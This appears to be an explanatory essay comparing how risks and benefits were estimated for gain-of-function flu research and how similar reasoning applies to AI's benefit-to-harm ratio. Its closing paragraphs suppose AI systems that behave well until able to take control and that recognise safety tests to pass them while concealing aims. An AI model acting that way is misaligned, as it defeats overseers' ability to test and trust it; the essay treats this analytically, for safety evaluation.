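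Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had an estimate ready by December. Federal records showed four accidental infections at high-security laboratories in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 5–60 per cent, the share of humanity that would catch the virus at 24–38 per cent, and the share of those who would die at 1–60 per cent. Multiplying these gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work. (They print two million as the lowest toll of a pandemic, but their inputs give about 17 million, and the figure of 2,000 fits only the larger number.)

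Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, started from the same federal records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, but calculated that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory far less than once in 33 billion years. He gave no death toll, but even if every such infection killed 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be at most about 0.04 deaths a year.

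How Fouchier's estimate comes to be about 40 million times lower (own arithmetic from the two papers):

| Step | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viruses, and infections per worker | 14 | No infection in the records involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating the staff | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
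| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients and their contacts |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some support from studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | Assumption |

Fouchier is right that the critics' figure ignored his safeguards, and Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves listed better containment and vaccination as reasons it might be too high. But nobody had measured the safeguards' combined effect. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier called adjusting for the safeguards "the key challenge in this debate".

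One weakness of Fouchier's calculation is how he treats a record of zero infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) point out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that such a record is compatible with any rate up to three divided by the number of laboratory-years. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this rule, which Kalra and Paddock also used for cars, gives an upper limit of 0.15 per cent, hardly less than the 0.2 per cent Fouchier wanted to replace. They add that accidental infections have occurred in secure laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that many others go unreported.

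The other weakness is that he multiplies the safeguards as if they fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure takes no antiviral drug and doesn't go into quarantine. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine reduces the average number of contacts by a factor of nine, not 100. Stephen Eubank, who models epidemics, warned more generally at a meeting of the government's biosecurity board that the average of a product is not the product of the averages. His slides are in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016).

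The consultancy Gryphon Scientific won a $1.1 million contract for the official assessment of gain-of-function (GOF) research and delivered 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, by two members of the firm, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), explains that the government had asked for the absolute risk, but missing data forced them to give only the relative risk. They found that human error mattered more than broken equipment. They could find only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories, so they borrowed error rates mainly from the aerospace and nuclear industries. They concluded that a flu strain as contagious as past pandemic strains, with a death rate of 5 per cent or more, would be riskier than any known natural strain, but they could not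 say how likely it was to escape.

Gryphon did offer one illustration. It knew of no infections at about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but if three had gone unnoticed, accidents there might start a pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, objects that such long intervals sound safe only until one counts the dead. He multiplied the chance of an infection (3 in 2,000), Gryphon's reduction for stricter laboratories (0.03), its chance that an infection becomes a pandemic (0.004) and a toll of 90 million:

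0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 × 90 million ≈ 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Klotz also thinks that Gryphon included an unnecessary step between infection and pandemic, and that the true figure is probably fifty times higher, at about 820. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's report suggests a 0.002–0.1 per cent annual chance that an American accident starts a pandemic, and that an escaped natural flu virus would kill 4–80 million people. Multiplying these ranges gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from accidents across the whole country, so the official estimate was still uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

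### Numbers for the risks and words for the benefits

Nobody produced a comparable figure for lives saved. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015) describes Gryphon's study of accidents as quantitative and its study of deliberate misuse as semi-quantitative, but uses neither word for its study of benefits. In an accident, a worker falls ill and infects others, some of whom die, and somebody can at least try to count these events. Years of other people's work separate an experiment on ferrets from a life saved by a vaccine, and no record shows how often one leads to the other.

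Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the H5N1 experiments should be compared with the other flu research the same money would have paid for, so only the additional benefit counts. They doubt there is much. Nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. Before 2009, researchers regarded one mutation, E627K, as a sign that a flu virus was dangerous, and it turned up repeatedly in the H5N1 experiments. When it appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus, it did not make the virus more contagious or the illness more severe.

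Gryphon was more favourable, concluding that techniques that make viruses grow faster are essential for producing enough vaccine. It also concluded that experiments on contagiousness help officials judge new animal viruses, although other data help more. Inglesby objected that most of the people Gryphon interviewed about benefits supported the research or worked for institutions that did. He also objected that Gryphon judged risks over five years but benefits with no time limit.

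The disagreement looks much the same ten years later. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes interviews with eight experts. Four said the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four disagreed. Seven agreed that it can be dangerous. One said it caused Covid-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the other seven named no outbreak that had definitely come from it. Covid-19's confirmed deaths, more than seven million, therefore may or may not belong in the record of research accidents. Funding for the research stopped again in June 2025, when the National Institutes of Health suspended it until the White House completes a new policy.

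Records show how many people die each year and of what, which gives estimates of AI's benefits a solid starting point. Extinction risk from AI has no accident record, so any ratio of benefits to harms that includes it depends on a number that is largely guesswork.

### The missing comparison

A randomised trial shows what would have happened without a treatment, because the control group doesn't get it. No such group exists for a technology that changes the whole world. The number of lives AI saves by finding a cure depends on when human researchers would have found it, but nobody will learn that date because they stop looking once the cure exists. Even for Covid-19 vaccines, with billions of recorded doses, two careful teams' estimates of lives saved differed by a factor of 13 to 18.

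Successful prevention is the hardest to see. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have failed at the start of the year 2000. Little went wrong, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that had spent far less also did fairly well, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. Even this rough comparison between countries may not be possible for AI safety work, because a country that banned advanced AI would still get many of the cures discovered elsewhere, and a catastrophe that began abroad would still reach it.

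### A forecast that nobody can score

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right more often than their rivals. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. This adds to the doubts about whether the published probabilities mean anything.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk is right. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, which makes survival 99.6 per cent likely. A rival estimate of 10 per cent makes survival 90 per cent likely. If the two estimates start with equal chances of being right, survival would raise the first's chance only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Extinction would be far stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by 26 to 1, but no humans would be left to use it.

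### When the argument is wrong

A risk estimate is also only as reliable as the argument behind it. In 1954 American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about six megatons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. It reacted strongly enough to raise the yield to 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A margin of error around the original figure would not have helped, because the mistake was in the physics used to calculate it.

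Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) show how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is right, times the chance that it is right, and the second is the same for the case in which it is wrong. If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent, the total is

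0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the figure the argument produced, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

Allowing for error changes Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years much more. If there is a 1 per cent chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is the critics' lowest figure of 0.01 per cent a year, the overall risk is about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times what he calculated. That is still small, but with a death toll of 17 million it means 17 expected deaths a year, about the same as Klotz's figure.

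The formula limits how low anyone can reasonably put the extinction risk from AI. An argument that the risk is 0.01 per cent allows a benefit-to-harm ratio R of up to about 10,000, counted in lives. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 5 per cent, the overall risk is about 0.5 per cent and R can't exceed about 200. High estimates need the same correction but change proportionally less. If someone has an argument that extinction is 99 per cent likely, but gives it a one-in-five chance of being wrong and would otherwise estimate 5 per cent, their overall estimate is about 80 per cent.

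The difficulty is deciding what risk to assume if the argument fails. In the first example, that risk was given as 1 per cent. If it had been one in 100,000, the total would have stayed close to one in a million. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, so a reader needs some other reason, such as an accident record or a rival theory, for choosing the risk.

### Shrinking large estimates

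Estimates that attract attention because they are large also tend to be too large. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) call this *The Optimizer's Curse*. A manager who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value will on average be disappointed, even if each estimate was unbiased, because analysts are more likely to have overestimated the winning project. The same applies to ratios. If ten people estimate an R whose true value is 1, and each is typically too high or too low by a factor of ten, the highest estimate will typically be about 35.

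Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a practical conclusion in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He recommended combining any estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed before seeing it, and giving rough estimates less weight. For ratios, the sum is easiest in powers of ten. Let the prior be centred on an R of 1, or 10⁰, with a spread (standard deviation) of one order of magnitude. Someone then presents an estimate of 1,000, or 10³, with an error of two orders. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by the square of its spread, so the prior gets 1 and the estimate ¼. The combined exponent is

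(1 × 0 + ¼ × 3)/(1 + ¼) = 0.6,

and 10^0.6 is about 4. The estimate of 1,000 has moved the central ratio from 1 to 4. There is still a 6 per cent chance that R is at least 100, and a 25 per cent chance that it is below 1.

A larger claimed ratio can justify a smaller adjustment if its error is also larger. A claimed ratio of a million, with an error of four orders of magnitude, raises the central ratio only to about 2.3.

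Karnofsky's method depends heavily on the prior, and people can reasonably disagree about what that should be. Someone who thinks AI resembles vaccines and nuclear power might start from a ratio of 100, and the same estimate of 1,000 would then give them about 160. Someone who thinks it resembles the arrival of a more capable species might start from 0.01 and end at 0.1. A prior centred on 1 isn't neutral, because it treats a technology that has cured nobody and one that ended smallpox as equally informative starting points. The method does show that a rough estimate of 1,000 can't support the claim by itself, and that the support has to come mostly from whatever made a high ratio plausible beforehand.

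Averaging the possible ratios would also be a mistake. In the example with a central ratio of 4, the average of R is about 33 because a few very high values pull it up, which would suggest that AI does 33 times as much good as harm. But the same beliefs give an average of about 2 for the inverse, harm divided by benefit, which would suggest that AI does twice as much harm as good. Calculating the expected benefit and the expected harm separately, then dividing, avoids this contradiction.

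### Averages that depend on rare outcomes

Working them out separately doesn't always help, because an expected value can be unstable. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare extreme outcomes contribute much or most of the average. Klotz's estimate of 16 deaths per laboratory-year, for example, is an average over more than five million laboratory-years, in which a single event kills 90 million people and nobody dies the rest of the time. Ten laboratories would probably go a century without a death whether his estimate was right or a hundred times too high, so their record couldn't be used to check it.

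A probability distribution with a heavy enough tail has no finite average. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He assumed that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly at higher temperatures, because we have too little data to rule it out. He also assumed that each further loss of income hurts more than the last, without limit as income approaches zero. The harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks, which makes the expected loss infinite and implies that people should give up almost everything now to protect the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Capping the worst-case harm avoids this result, but the answer then depends on the cap.

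William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution has a very heavy tail and the harm has no limit. Together these conditions imply that a society should spend almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves that way. He also thought that people would learn as the climate changed and could still correct course. His first point is convincing as mathematics, but his point about learning applies less well to a sudden catastrophe.

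The theorem doesn't apply to most of the calculations about AI, because the harm in them is limited. If we count only people now alive, it can't exceed 8.3 billion deaths. Jones's models give death a value of zero instead of minus infinity, so the loss in them is limited too. The problem returns when we count future people, because nothing obvious limits their number. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that ten billion people are still to be born, and that each tenfold larger number is five times less likely. Each tenfold step then adds twice as much to the expected number of people as the one before. If we stop at a trillion people, the expected number is 14 billion. If we stop at 10²³, the number that Bostrom thought one group of galaxies could hold at one time, it is 33 trillion. We have no evidence about where to stop, but the choice changes the expected loss from extinction by a factor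 of more than 2,000.

### Who makes the estimates

Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health funded his work on flu in ferrets and that he was an inventor on a related patent. He concluded that restarting the research was sensible. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct the assessment, but they had also taken a public position. Eubank disclosed more than most. He showed the board a slide of his own "significant sources of bias", which included government funding, earlier public statements and a belief in mathematical models.

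Excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the expertise. To learn how often researchers handle infected ferrets, Gryphon interviewed only the researchers, because nobody else knew. Similarly, companies that sell AI employ many of the people who understand it best. These companies gain from forecasts of cures. They may also gain from warnings, which advertise how powerful their products are and can lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Organisations that warn about extinction depend on donors who fear it, and safety researchers have built careers on the problem. Sceptical academics can win readers by arguing that both the forecasts and the warnings are exaggerated.

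It is hard to correct for these interests because they can bias estimates in different directions, sometimes even for the same person. Amodei predicts both cures and catastrophe, and his company could profit if people believe either prediction. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as an OpenAI employee's warning that could lead to restrictions on OpenAI, deserves more weight.

Having a stake in the result matters much less when someone else can repeat the measurement. Waymo benefits if its cars look safe, but the insurers' research institute found almost the same drop in injury crashes as the company did. Nobody can check an estimated probability of extinction by repeating a measurement.

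### What can be checked

Some of the inputs can be tested within a few years. The table starts from the example in which AI postpones 186 million deaths and has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, so R is 0.2.

How far different kinds of evidence could move R in the example (own arithmetic; the assumptions are in the text below):

| Evidence | What it tests | R could change from 0.2 to |
|---|---|---|
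| Mortality trials | Whether today's medical AI prevents deaths | 0.2 (almost no change) |
| Drug approvals | How many years AI brings cures forward | 0.06 to 0.9 |
| Near-term forecasts | Whose judgement to trust | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Incident records | How often safeguards fail | Unclear |
| Safety tests | Whether a particular system is dangerous | 0.01 to 1.9 |

Mortality trials give the clearest evidence. A trial with about 24,000 patients would have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a fall in deaths as large as the one the Taiwanese ECG alerts achieved, and hospitals could run several such trials in different countries. But even if ten million patients received the alerts and 70,000 of them survived as a result, that would be less than a thousandth of the 186 million. These trials matter more for helping patients now and learning whether doctors act on a program's output than for estimating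 the ratio.

Drug approvals are more direct evidence of the benefit. If AI only shortens development by three years, instead of bringing cures forward by ten, R falls to 0.06. If it brings them forward by 45 years, R rises to 0.9. A single approval will prove little. Success rates are better evidence, but about 45 AI-designed drugs would have to complete Phase 2 to give researchers a good chance of showing that half succeed there, rather than the usual 30 per cent or so. Even a higher success rate would not show how long human researchers would have needed without AI.

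The accuracy of near-term forecasts can show whose judgement to trust about p. Of the two groups discussed earlier, the worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. A reader who trusts them equally gets an average of 10 per cent. Suppose both groups forecast what AI will be able to do over the next two years, and the results turn out to be ten times as likely on the sceptics' forecasts as on the worried group's. The weights become ten to one and the average falls to 1.9 per cent. If all of that risk is treated as extinction, R rises to 1.1. If the results instead favour the worried group by the same ratio, the average rises to 18 per cent and R halves. The shift is smaller if skill at predicting AI in the near term is a poor guide to skill at predicting the end of the century, which may well be the case.

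Incident records have worked in other industries. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. According to Ritterson and Casagrande, a United Airlines flight had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The American aviation authority then set up a system in which crews can report mistakes without blame. The accident rate is now about a third of what it was in the early 1970s, though other improvements surely helped. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a similar system for biological laboratories and thought $5 million a year for research and tracking would make a real difference. GAO separately recommended a single body to assess the combined risk from all high-security laboratories, but the government had not created one by December 2025.

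Near misses are useful because they are common enough to count. If an AI system is used 10,000 times without a serious accident, we can conclude only that the accident rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if two of three safeguards failed in 50 of those uses, and the third is known to fail one time in 50, the expected accident rate is about 1 in 10,000. A register of near misses would need to include the number of uses as well as the failures, and companies would have to report honestly. It would be least useful for a system that behaves well until it is able to take control, because there would be no near misses to record before then.

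Safety tests could move R the most. A hypothetical test might fail 90 per cent of dangerous systems and pass 95 per cent of safe ones. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, passing this test lowers that chance to 1.2 per cent and raises R from 0.2 to 1.9. Failing it raises the chance to 67 per cent and cuts R to 0.01. But if dangerous systems can recognise the test and half of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to 5.5 per cent and raises R only to 0.4. So the value of a test depends on how often it catches systems that are concealing something. Researchers can measure that, at least for present systems, by training a model to conceal an aim and asking colleagues who don't know the aim to find it.
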